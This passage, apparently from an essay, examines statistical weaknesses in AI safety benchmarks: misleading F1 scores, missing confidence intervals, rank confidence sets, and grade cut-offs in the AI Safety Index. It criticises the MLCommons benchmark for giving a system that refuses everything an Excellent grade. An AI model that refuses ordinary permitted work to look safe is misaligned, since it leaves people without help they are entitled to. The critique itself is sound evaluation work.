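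An early look at seven models suggested a trade-off between the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so claims about how benchmarks relate need many more than seven models. The one strong link in the study (0.72, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge) was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

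R-Judge's headline score also rewards a model that can't tell safe from unsafe. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records really are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is

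2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five distinguished between safe and unsafe records to some extent. If 80% of the records were unsafe, the same useless strategy would score 0.889. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives it only 0.5, the same as guessing.

Readers can check any benchmark by asking what a model would score if it always gave the same answer. In the MLCommons benchmark, a system that refused everything would get an Excellent. Maple and colleagues recognise the problem and advise reading the grades alongside tests of capability, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe. Measuring how often the system refuses harmless requests would address the problem more directly.

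Benchmarks also tend to treat all failures alike. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their thresholds. Two models with the same score could therefore cause very different amounts of harm when they fail.

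### When a lead is too small to settle the order

Suppose one model responds safely to 93% of 500 prompts and another to 91% of a different 500. The standard errors are about 1.1 and 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point lead runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points. Two equally safe models would differ by at least 2 points about a quarter of the time. If the gap stayed at 2 points, each model would need about 1,400 prompts before the interval excluded zero.

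This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmarks often reuse them. Suppose an evaluator rewrites 264 requests with 11 attacks each to get 2,904 responses. If a model's responses to rewrites of the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,904 responses carry only as much information as 2,904 / (1 + 10 × 0.2) = 968 independent ones. A margin of error calculated from 2,904 would be too small by a factor of about 1.7. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals, so many readers won't have a margin to check.

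With more than two developers, an evaluator can give each one a confidence set, the range of ranks that the data can't rule out. The evaluator tests every pair of developers to find the clear leads, then works out the possible ranks as for hidden conditions, but with margins based on random error instead of an assumed limit.

The evaluator has to be stricter when it makes many comparisons. Four developers form six pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by six, which raises the required gap from 1.96 to 2.64 standard errors. The table applies this correction to four developers with 500 independent prompts each.

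| Developer | Safe responses | Rank by score | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| P | 93% | 2 | 2–3 |
| Q | 91% | 3 | 2–4 |
| R | 86% | 4 | 3–4 |

If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, all four ranges would be right at once at least 95% of the time. Q's lead over R is about 2.5 standard errors. That would be convincing if they were the only two developers, but it falls just short when four are compared.

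Evaluators often report close scores as ties. This is better than inventing an order, but it can still mislead. If the data can't separate developer P from Q, or Q from R, but P is clearly ahead of R, a tie between all three would hide P's lead over R. A tie between only P and Q would wrongly suggest that Q is clearly ahead of R. Publishing the confidence sets avoids both problems.

Readers can't calculate confidence sets for the *AI Safety Index* because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, but a rough guess shows which gaps to trust. Suppose five experts graded each domain, their grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 points (the difference between a C and a B-), and their disagreements were independent. The difference between two companies' overall scores would then have a standard error of about 0.18 points. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind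 would be about 1.5 standard errors, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would be negligible. Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant for a single comparison but not after correcting for all 36 pairs. The real standard errors could be smaller if strict experts were strict with every company.

### Cut-offs between grades

Grade bands keep readers from over-interpreting small differences within a band, but they exaggerate small differences across a cutoff. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 points short of a C+. The index's table gives it a C, with an arrow marking a fall from last time, while the results text gives it a C+. Each domain had five experts, and if one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C in a single domain, the table would have shown no arrow.

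The rounding rule matters even more. The table rounds every score down, so a company needs at least 0.7 to get a D-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. One of the institute's main findings, that three companies fail (one each from the United States, China and Europe), depends on rounding down.

Luck can also change a system's grade. Suppose a system and the MLCommons reference both have a true unsafe rate of 11% on plain requests. If their results are independent, the system has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 1.5 times the reference's rate and getting a Fair instead of a Good. With 264 plain requests, a single unsafe response is a rate of 0.4%, so a system can meet the 0.1% limit for Excellent only if it gives no unsafe responses. But that result is consistent with a true rate as high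 as 1.1%.

Bands also change what developers have reason to work on. In the MLCommons example with a reference at 20%, a developer whose system is unsafe 31% of the time moves up a grade by getting just below 30%. A developer at 28% keeps the same grade whether it cuts its rate to 11%, a far bigger improvement, or slips to 29%. A grade like this isn't incentive-compatible, even if the underlying score is. Developers near a cut-off also have the most to gain from trying many versions.

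The easiest way for a developer to pass a cut-off may not involve making its models safer. xAI scored 0.65 in the *AI Safety Index* and needed 0.70 to avoid an F. If the ten information-sharing indicators were weighted equally, full marks for answering the survey could have added up to 0.07 points, enough to avoid the F.

An evaluator can reduce these incentives by publishing the score next to the grade, with the score more prominent, so that developers still get credit for improvements within a band. It can also show two grades when a score's margin of error crosses a cut-off. OpenAI's grade would then be "C or C+", and readers wouldn't mistake a gap of 0.02 points for a decline in safety.
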